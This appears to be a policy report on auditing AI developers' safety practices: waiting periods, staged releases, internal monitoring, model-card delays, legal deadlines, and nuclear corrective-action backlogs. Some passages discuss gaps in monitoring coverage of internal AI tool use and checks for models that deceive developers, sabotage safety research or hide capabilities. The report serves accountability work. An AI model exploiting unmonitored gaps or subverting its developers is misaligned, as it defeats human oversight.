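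Any fixed waiting period needs an exception for emergencies, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for that incident only, and a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission. Anthropic's exemption for security work would allow a faster response because the company wouldn't need permission, but the company itself would decide what counts as security work. Some projects are hard to classify. For example, teaching a model not to cheat on its training tasks makes it safer and probably also better at research.

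Patel's rule creates a different problem. If a company had a model that was too dangerous to release, it could not use that model to train a safer successor, and it would have a reason to release the model early to start the waiting period. If the rule had applied to Mythos and Anthropic had released the model on 24 June, Anthropic could not have used it to help train a successor until 23 August, 180 days after internal use began.

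How much progress a company loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is than the one it replaces. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a company that keeps using the old one for 14 days loses a little over one day of progress. If it would double the speed, the company loses seven days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the combined effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. The figures are at least as uncertain as the forecast, but it is plausible that the delays would be limited, since researchers can keep using the best model already available.

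The same waits would be more useful for testing. A 14-day wait includes ten working days, half the European Code's benchmark. If a flaw again takes one tester an average of 40 working days to find, that tester would find about 22% of the flaws in 14 calendar days, about two thirds in 60 and 80% in 90. A wait that hardly slows research could still be useful if the company used the time for testing and kept the model away from its systems until the wait ended.

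Global News attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to investor pressure on AI companies. A company that waits alone also loses ground to rivals that do not, which is why Amodei wants a law. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the law would require companies to assess risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and regulators could block either.

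### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced a second kind of delay in the same essay. Anthropic has pushed back the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

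The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining starts. But it also offers some evidence for the delay. Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

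The delay remains hard to use as an indicator because any company can lengthen it on paper by claiming an earlier original date. A better record would include the planned date, filed with an evaluator beforehand, and the security and alignment conditions the company must meet before pretraining. If the company met them in three weeks, the right delay would be three weeks. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the 14-day rule, since Anthropic has not said that anyone outside the company will check it or log which jobs used the new model.

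### Exposure and stop conditions in a staged release

A developer that opens access in stages gets evidence from each group before admitting the next. That evidence depends on how much the group uses the model and what it lets the model do. Requests per day, with a separate count for those in which the model can use tools, measure this exposure better than the number of accounts, because one company running agents all night may generate more activity than a thousand people asking for recipes.

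The table shows a release by the imaginary company. For each step, the company planned a minimum time and wrote down stop conditions, which are findings that would prevent any wider release. These might include a confirmed break-in at an outside organisation, or more than 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeeding.

| Group with access | Requests a day | Planned minimum | Days spent | Stop conditions checked before the next widening |
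|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testers | 2,000 | 10 days | 10 | Yes |
| All staff | 20,000 | 14 days | 15 | Yes |
| 40 partner companies | 100,000 | 14 days | 6 | No, two days afterwards |
| Paying customers | 5 million | 14 days | 14 | Yes |
| Everyone | 20 million | None | Ongoing | No further widening |

The company checked the conditions in time for three of the four expansions of access, so it could report 75%. But the check it did not complete in time was due before a fiftyfold increase in use. With so few steps, it should publish the full table rather than only the percentage.

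In six days, the partners made 600,000 requests. If none caused a serious incident, the rate could still be as high as three in 600,000, at 95% confidence, which is 25 serious incidents a day at 5 million daily requests. Waiting the full 14 days would have lowered that figure only to about 11, so the planned jump was too large in any case. A cautious developer could limit the first day at each step to the total number of requests the previous step had handled without a serious incident, so that the plausible number of incidents that day would be at most three. After the partners' six days, the company could allow 600,000 requests a day, then move to 5 million after nine days without a serious incident.

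This calculation relies on each group using the model much as the next one will, and on the company noticing incidents when they happen. Companies usually choose early partners because they are trustworthy, so their use reveals little about what criminals will try. Some harms also take weeks to come to light regardless of use, so each step needs a minimum number of days as well as a minimum amount of use.

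In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix security flaws in important software. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement. A count of approved partners would therefore have understated exposure from the start and left out the users Anthropic was most worried about. Developers should measure exposure from access logs and treat unauthorised access as a stop condition.

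Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until the automated misuse classifiers improve. This is a kind of stop condition, but outsiders cannot tell how good the classifiers have to become. Anthropic could publish the detection rate it requires, or give it to an evaluator if publishing it would help attackers, and later report whether the released model met it.

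Companies sometimes have to reduce access as well. Claude Fable, for example, was rolled back during the period that Brinton studied. Records of a staged release should therefore include how long the company takes to cut off access after a stop condition is met. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a control that can stop a research workload's further model output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay probably comes from deciding to give the order.

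### Four indicators for internal use

The same imaginary company could report four numbers about its own use of new models each quarter.

| Indicator | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models reviewed before first internal use | Models with a signed review before anyone used them for work, divided by all models used for work | Staff label early work as testing |
| Days of testing at that point | Days on which testers worked on that checkpoint or a very similar one | The company counts waiting days as testing |
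| Internal tool use under monitoring | Monitored tool actions divided by all tool actions | Unmonitored systems are missing from the total |
| Exceptions granted | Every early or unmonitored use, with its purpose, approver and end date | Staff stop asking for permission |

The first needs a list of models drawn from access logs, for the same reason that review coverage does. The second should list each model's testing time rather than give an average, because one model with 60 days of testing and five with two days each would average about 12 days.

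Monitoring coverage has changed quickly. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, which drew on companies' public materials, raised the concern that internal AI use was largely unmonitored, even when models wrote security-critical code. In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, it said it monitored every internal deployment that uses tools.

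These statements have different denominators. A claim to monitor every deployment is stronger than a claim to monitor only those of the most capable models, and neither gives the share of individual actions that the monitors examined. A company with 2 million tool actions a day and 98% coverage would leave 40,000 a day unexamined. The unexamined actions may well be in older or improvised systems, where the other controls are also weakest. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, so a team short of computing power has a reason to seek an exemption.

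Coverage also doesn't measure what happens after an alert. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing when uncertain is a sensible default, but an agent could continue for about an hour first. The company should therefore report how long staff take to pause activity in practice and how many alerts passed the deadline without a pause. It could also stage harmless violations and report how many the monitors caught.

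The number of exceptions is the hardest figure to interpret. Zero could mean that the rules suit everyone's work or that people ignore them. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the figure to watch is the number of jobs that staff classed as safety work and ran on the new model during the 14 days. If 20 out of 200 such jobs were really capability research, an auditor who examined 20 of the 200 at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one misclassified job.

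Outsiders are starting to get the access such an audit needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

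## Late safety documents and missed deadlines

Until a developer publishes a model's system card, most people using the model cannot find out what dangers the developer's tests found. Documentation delay is the number of days from first public access to the card's publication. First public access should mean the first day people outside the company could use the model without an individual invitation, even if they had to pay.

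The measure needs only two dates, and outsiders can usually see both, so a company has less control over it than over review coverage. But a company can dispute the launch date by arguing that an early release was not a real launch.

### "Experimental" and "preview" releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days opened it to free users of its chatbot. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a limited way to get feedback, and that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had finished its tests before the release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google opened a paid "preview" to developers on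 4 April. The first card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April.

The delay therefore depends on which label one accepts as the start of the launch.

| Start of the clock | Date | Delay of the first card |
|---|---|---|
| "Experimental" release | 25 March 2025 | 22 days |
| Paid "preview" | 4 April 2025 | 12 days |
| General availability | 17 June 2025 | None; the card was 62 days early |

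In the April card, Google DeepMind promised a fuller technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google would choose that date, so it could hardly publish the report late. The report came out in June, about three months after the public first got the model.

Release labels can also change later. The April card was for Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview", but in its 9 May update Google DeepMind called the March model "Experimental (03-25)". An auditor should therefore record who had access on which day and ignore the release's name.

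Sixty British lawmakers made a similar point in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published in August 2025. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to commit to a set timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers and say exactly when they tested. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers of Gemini 2.5. The letter had complained that Google would not confirm the institute's involvement, which became public about five months after the release.

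### Release and publication dates

The table gives both dates for some of the best-known launches of 2025 and 2026.

| Model | First access outside the company | Safety document | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | It had tested the product before launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
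| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | None to count | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | An adviser said xAI had run the tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | None needed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | None needed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | None needed |
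| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, selected organisations only | 7 April 2026 | 0 | None needed |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | By 19 May 2026 | 0 | None needed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, restricted access | By 13 October 2026 | 0 to 13 days | Unknown |

OpenAI first released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the system card three weeks later, on the day it extended access to cheaper plans. There was no delay if measured from that wider release, but thousands of people had already been using the product.

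In 2023, leading developers promised the White House reports on major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because other models, including o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks, and this argument fits the wording of the promise fairly well. OpenAI later put the results of some standard safety tests for GPT-4.1 on a public web page. Google had a weaker case because it had advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It nevertheless called the charge that it had broken its promises "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

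xAI's case was different again. Soon after it released Grok 4, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results until the card appeared six weeks after launch.

The delays in the table are much shorter in 2026, but that doesn't establish that California's SB 53, which took effect that January, shortened them. The table includes the 2025 launches because they were notorious. OpenAI published GPT-5's card on launch day in August 2025, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro in November, before the law applied to either. A fair comparison would need every launch in both years.

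An average publication delay would also need a rule for missing documents. OpenAI's two 2025 launches in the table would average 23 days, because GPT-4.1 has no card and would be left out of the calculation. A company could therefore improve its average by never publishing its most delayed cards. Developers should report the number of launches without a card separately.

The Mythos row shows that when a company doesn't release a model to the public, the measured delay in publishing its card depends heavily on the starting date. Anthropic published the card on the day it announced the model, but its staff had already been using Mythos for 42 days, which is as long as the public waited for Grok 4's card.

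The date a model card was first published can be hard to find. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, gives the date of each card's last update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, which would give a delay of 94 days instead of 22. A card cannot have first appeared after its last update, so the date still sets an upper limit on the delay. Google last updated the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October, so its delay is at most 13 days. Companies could remove this uncertainty by also listing the first publication date.

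A publication date alone is of little use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026, but whether it was late depends on which day counts as first public access.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash

Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on 19 May 2026 (van Weelie, 2026, *Google Releases Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* complained that Google had published no safety card for it, but Google's list shows that the card was last updated on launch day. The writer may have looked before the card went up, or missed it. The newsletter also faulted Google for not disclosing its "Preparedness Framework" classifications, although that framework is OpenAI's.

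The complaint had some merit, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is seven pages long, and on nine topics, from training data to safety policies, it refers the reader to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash. It does report new automated tests comparing the two models, new red-teaming by specialist teams, and extra cybersecurity tests, which Google ran because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold. Google concluded that the new model was still below the company's critical level for cyber ability.

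For the other severe risks, Google relied on its earlier tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found that the model reached no critical level under the company's safety framework. Google judged that 3.5 Flash was not meaningfully more capable in those areas and so was unlikely to reach one either. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the comparison is sound, but the card gives no scores that would let an outsider check it.

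Gemini 3.5 Flash, launched in May 2026, had no equivalent of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks from the previous November. In July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model with a full report listed on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. Readers who wanted detailed evidence at launch had to go back six months, to a report on a model two steps removed from 3.5 Flash. The launch still gets a perfect score on documentation delay, which measures only when a document appeared, not what it contains.

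### Deadlines in law

Until 2026, these deadlines were mostly promises, but SB 53 has since made the transparency report a legal duty. A system card can serve as that report if it contains the required information, including the release date and, for a large developer, the role of outside evaluators.

| Law or code | What is due | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, since January 2026 | Transparency report | At or before deployment | $1 million per violation |
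| SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use, sent to the state | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Changed safety framework, with reasons | 30 days after a material change | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
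| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Transparency report | At or before deployment | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| RAISE Act | Disclosure statement filed with a state office | Before the model operates in New York | $1,000 a day |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report, sent to the EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with up to 15 business days' grace | Fines under the AI Act |

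According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever the developer calls the release. A report can therefore be due before the public gets access. Anthropic probably owed its report on the day it gave Claude Mythos Preview to outside organisations, because they used the model to find and fix security flaws.

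But the law excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Doshi described an experimental release as a way to get feedback before the real launch, which comes close to that exception. A company would struggle to persuade a court that it gave millions of people a free chatbot mainly for evaluation, but it might have a better chance with a preview for a few hundred developers.

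SB 53 also replaces the test OpenAI used to decide whether GPT-4.1 needed a system card. The law covers models based on the computing power used to train them, even if the same company has a better model.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the law does not specify how a court should treat a six-week delay compared with a one-day delay.

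Outsiders also cannot count late summaries of internal use, because developers send them confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services and the state's public records law does not apply to them. A model that went into internal use the day after one summary could be in use for three months before the next was due. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents. Adding the number of late summaries to that report would be useful and would reveal no secrets.

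New York's law closely follows California's. The state's governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The law doesn't cover companies that only build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a business that sells a product based on GPT-5.5 doesn't have to file its own report.

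New York's daily fine is the only penalty in the table that grows with the delay. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers that fail to file a required statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services face a fine of $1,000 a day. At that rate, a delay as long as Grok 4's would cost $42,000, a small sum for a large developer.

Only the European Code has an explicit rule for lateness. A company that has signed it must give the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market. It gets up to 15 more business days if it promptly sends an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. As a rough comparison, the public waited 16 weekdays for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card, 17 for deep research's and 30 for Grok 4's. All three would have missed the extended deadline, although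 the Code did not exist when Google and OpenAI published theirs. Signing is voluntary, but companies use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine them under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Legal deadlines seem to prompt companies to publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the new documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

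### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex with the model, so its documentation delay was zero. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 with the same launch. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had skipped a step that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

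GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High for cybersecurity. For models with that rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

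That defence has two weak points. First, OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that these tests could not settle the question, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on benchmarks of autonomous work. Second, OpenAI concedes that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and says that it clarified it in the card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the original wording ambiguous, and accused OpenAI of neither following its plan nor updating it before the release.

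Calvin's objection concerns when OpenAI's reviewers settled on the narrower reading. If they did so months earlier, they were applying an existing rule to a new model, but if they did so while deciding whether to launch, they may have chosen the reading that let the launch go ahead. The card was public on time in either case. A company could remove this doubt by keeping a dated log of how it interprets its framework and publishing each entry before the first launch that relies on it.

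California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, but the disagreement over the framework's wording is still unresolved.

### Missed evaluation deadlines

Companies can also be late with the tests themselves. In October 2024, when Anthropic announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported its first review of how well it had followed the old one. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Its rules had been unclear about how to record changes to its provisional tests, and standard techniques might have got slightly better performance out of the model on some evaluations. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It said it had used the three days to improve the tests, and its models were still far enough from the danger thresholds.

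The judgement is plausible, although Anthropic was judging itself. The policy required evaluations at least every three months, so a three-day delay was an overrun of about 3%, and a model well short of a threshold is unlikely to cross it in that time. The technique problem was potentially more serious, because a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability can place a dangerous model below the threshold, while a late test can still give the right answer. An indicator of missed deadlines would have recorded the delay but missed the technique problem.

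Anthropic's new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed testing. Under the new interval, the late evaluations would have been almost three months early. Anthropic may well be right that fewer, better tests are safer, but comparisons of its punctuality before and after October 2024 need to account for the change.

xAI missed a deadline by much more. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the date had passed. The final version is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline and the same day as the Grok 4 card. xAI had launched Grok 4 in the meantime, so the lateness had a practical effect: its most capable model went on sale while the company's safety rules were still a draft.

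Voluntary disclosures like Anthropic's may become rarer. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so admitting that a test ran three days late could mean admitting to a violation. The law forbids materially false statements about compliance but does not require companies to announce every lapse. Its whistleblower protections may matter more. Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and large developers must let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The attorney general will publish anonymised summaries of these reports from 2027.

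### Slow writing or late testing

A late card can mean that the company launched before finishing its tests, or that it finished them before launch but was slow to write them up. The length of the delay doesn't show which happened. The following example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's real release and card publication dates, with two invented dates for the last test.

| | Slow writing | Late testing |
|---|---|---|
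| Last test finished (invented) | 10 March | 10 April |
| Model released | 25 March | 25 March |
| Card published | 16 April | 16 April |
| Time from last test to card | 37 days | 6 days |
| Documentation delay | 22 days | 22 days |

In the first case, Google's reviewers would have had all the results 15 days before the release, while in the second, the public would have been using the model for 16 days before the tests ended. To distinguish these cases, the card should give the date the company finished the last test it relied on, next to the date of the launch decision. Google told Fortune that its evaluations came before the release, and publishing this date would have been an easy way to support that claim.

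One date for the whole card would penalise companies for continuing to test after a launch, which is usually a good thing to do. Dating each result would be fairer. If 17 of a card's 20 results precede the launch decision, readers can look at the other three and decide whether the company should have waited for them.

A company could record a rough first run as the finished test and repeat it properly after launch, so each date should refer to the final result on a named checkpoint. Outside evaluators can confirm some of these dates from their own logs, as METR could for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company could also give an evaluator its draft card on the day of the launch decision, so that the evaluator could later compare the draft with the published version. The EU's interim report could serve the same purpose, since it would record what the company knew when the model went on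 sale.

The date of the last test would also show how long reviewers had to read the results before launch. If the last test ended the evening before, the company could still publish the card on time, but its reviewers would have had only one night to read the results.

Publishing a model card late is a fault even when the tests were complete. Independent researchers waited six weeks to examine xAI's evidence on Grok 4, while people were already relying on the model. A company knows its launch date in advance and can start drafting early. There are sometimes good reasons for a delay, such as removing details that would help somebody build a weapon, and one late card may mean only that a key staff member was ill. If the cards are late at launch after launch, the company is choosing release dates that leave no time to write them.

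## Corrective-action backlogs in nuclear power and aviation

Tests, reviews and published documents reduce risk only if someone fixes the faults they reveal. Nuclear plants and airlines have recorded such fixes for decades, and regulators have inspected the records. In several cases, a dangerous fault went uncorrected with little sign of it in the backlog.

### From report to closure at a nuclear plant

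American rules require the operator of a nuclear plant to find and correct faults promptly. For serious faults, the operator must also find the cause and prevent the fault from recurring. Each plant does this through a corrective action programme, which may handle several thousand reports a year. In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out how its inspectors judge these programmes.

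Suppose a technician notices that a pump in the emergency cooling system is vibrating. She files a report, as the NRC expects staff to do even for small faults. Because the pump is safety equipment, someone must also tell the control room promptly, so that operators can judge whether it would work in an emergency. If it would not, the plant's licence may give them only a limited time to restore it before they must shut down the reactor.

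Staff then screen the report, ranking it by its importance to safety. Most faults are minor and need only a simple repair. For the most serious class, engineers must find the root cause and check how far the problem extends. If a maintenance crew had fitted the pump's bearing wrongly, for instance, the engineers would also inspect other pumps the crew had serviced.

A manager gives each repair an owner and a due date based on the fault's importance. The plant can postpone or cancel a repair, but the NRC expects staff to evaluate the consequences first and arrange other protection if necessary. Staff should close the report only when the repair has corrected the original fault. For the most serious faults, they check later that the fix worked and may have to devise another if it did not.

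NRC inspectors sample all of this. They look at fault reports during their other inspections, search for trends twice a year and examine at least seven issues in depth each year. The trend review can include the plant's own backlog lists. Every three years a team assesses the whole programme and, for some issues, looks back at least five years. Inspectors also compare the faults they find with those the plant had already recorded. If a department reports hardly any faults, they consider whether its staff are failing to report them.

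The NRC has sharply cut its team inspections of corrective action programmes. The October 2023 procedure budgeted about 250 hours for an inspection every two years, or 125 hours a year (NRC, 2023). A May 2026 revision moved the inspection to every three years, and the current version, from September 2026, budgets 64 to 81 hours for it, or 21 to 27 hours a year. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* records the decision to use a smaller team and limit the inspection to the corrective action programme. These changes were part of wider cuts. *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (American Nuclear Society) reports that the staff's proposals, with changes already approved, would reduce annual inspection time from 2,018 hours to 1,245. *NRC adopts ROP updates* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reported the changes' adoption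 in March 2026.

The team no longer has to cover whether employees feel free to raise concerns. Slides by two NRC engineers, Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, list this topic among the optional yearly samples. Yet every backlog figure depends on people reporting what they see. In February 2021, fuel overheated and was damaged at a research reactor in Maryland run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Gahan (2023), in *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation*, the reactor's corrective action programme was ineffective, and staff had come to regard it as "at best, a paperwork exercise". People who think that way may not report a fault, which would make the backlog shorter than it should be.

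### Backlog measures and Little's law

The simplest measure of a backlog is the number of open items. The overdue share is the fraction of open items past their due date. An item's age is the time since somebody reported the fault, so moving the due date does not change it. Two other useful counts are extensions, meaning the times staff moved a due date, and repeat findings, meaning faults that came back after staff closed the report.

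Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the size of a backlog with the speed of the work:

open items = new items per month × average months open.

If a plant receives 30 new items a month and has a steady backlog of 120, Little's law gives an average of four months to close an item, whatever order staff work in. The law doesn't apply when the backlog is growing. If staff close only 25 items a month, the backlog grows by five a month and reaches 180 after a year. If staff take items in the order they arrive, a fault reported then will take 7.2 months to close (180 divided by 25). Dividing by the 30 new items instead would give six months, which is too short. To bring the backlog back to 120 within another year, staff would have to close 35 items a month.

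By the same law, a shrinking backlog can be a bad sign. If employees become reluctant to report faults and new items fall from 30 a month to 20, the backlog will shrink from 120 to 80 even though repairs take as long as before.

An average of four months can describe very different plants. The table compares two imaginary ones.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| New items a month | 30 | 30 |
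| Time to close | 4 months for every item | 2 months for 27 items, 22 months for the other 3 |
| Average time open | 4 months | 4 months |
| Open items | 120 | 120 |
| Average age of the open items | 2 months | 6.5 months |
| Overdue share, if all items are due in 6 months | 0% | 40% |

Plant B closes 90% of its items twice as fast as Plant A, but the slowest 10% make up 66 of its 120 open items. If those are the hard and dangerous faults, Plant B has the worse problem. The overdue share reflects these slow items only if managers don't extend their due dates. If managers gave them 22 months instead of six, the overdue share would fall to zero without anyone finishing a repair sooner, while the average age of open items would stay at 6.5 months.

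Neither age nor the overdue share measures whether a repair worked. If a tenth of the faults that Plant A closes each month come back, three of the next month's 30 new items will be old faults. Each gets an age of zero and a new due date, so staff have to link new reports to earlier ones to see the repetition.

### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the water had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water there. According to the NRC, if the lining had failed, the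 reactor would have lost coolant and the plant's emergency systems would have started.

Staff found the cavity by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Energy Department. They were repairing the cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. But the plant's records had contained signs of the leak for years. The NRC's September 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* lists many of them.

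| Date | Entry in the plant's records | What the plant did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 onwards | A proposal for openings that would make the lid easier to inspect and clean | Deferred it at least 11 times |
| 1996 | A report of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, only 50 to 60% of which staff could inspect | Left the report open for nearly three years, then closed it |
| 1998 to 2001 | Boric acid building up on the air coolers around the reactor | Cleaned the coolers 28 times |
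| 2000 | Reports of heavy leakage and red-brown deposits | Washed off some of the deposits without evaluating corrosion |
| 2001 | A report of filters clogging in the leak-detection system | Described a plan to find the leak, but tracked no action to completion |

An overdue count would have given little warning. The 1996 report may have been overdue for part of the time it was open, depending on whether anyone extended its due date. But staff closed it about three years before the discovery, partly because they assumed that dry boric acid would not corrode the lid. Closing it would have improved the plant's figures by removing one of the oldest items from the backlog. The deferred proposal would not have counted as overdue either, because each deferral came with a decision that safety did not require the work.

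Other numbers might have been better warning signs. Eleven deferrals of one proposal would stand out on any list that recorded them, and so would the age of the 1996 report while it was open. The cleaning jobs would have been the clearest sign if anyone had linked them. The engineer in charge opened a ticket for the next cleaning as soon as the last one was over, so each ticket could close on time while the leak continued. Even with the jobs linked, someone would have had to ask why the coolers needed cleaning so often.

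The plant had also had a chance to learn from a similar fault in 1998, when boric acid corroded the nuts on a valve and dissolved one completely. The corrective actions included a one-hour training session on acid corrosion, which left out some of the people who inspected for it. Some attendees took part in the 2000 inspection and cleaning of the lid, when staff again failed to evaluate the corrosion. The plant could record the training as complete even though it had not changed what people did. Testing whether staff recognised red-brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel would have been a better check than attendance.

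Some staff told the task force that they had been under pressure to finish refuelling shutdowns on schedule and had assumed that the acid was harmless. The leak limit may also have reassured them, because the plant could lose up to one gallon of water a minute from unidentified sources before it had to act. In the last four months of 1998 the leak rate rose about tenfold but stayed under the limit. A rule that compared the rate with its long-term average would have triggered a warning much earlier.

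The NRC's own indicators were no better. The agency's 2001 revision of *Identification and Resolution of Problems* stated the premise that weaknesses in corrective action programmes "will manifest themselves as performance issues", which inspections or performance indicators would then pick up. It also dropped an instruction to check the collective risk of a plant's maintenance backlog. A year later, the Davis-Besse case showed that such a weakness could last a long time before the regulator noticed. The task force that reviewed the case concluded that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had.

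The NRC changed its procedure in 2003 to give more attention to long-standing problems, and its inspection teams still look back five years for slow processes such as the build-up of boric acid. Since 2006, according to NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, it has also looked for signs of weakness in safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that affect how seriously people take safety. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the plant's owner had dealt with its organisational problems.

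### Time limits on airliner defects

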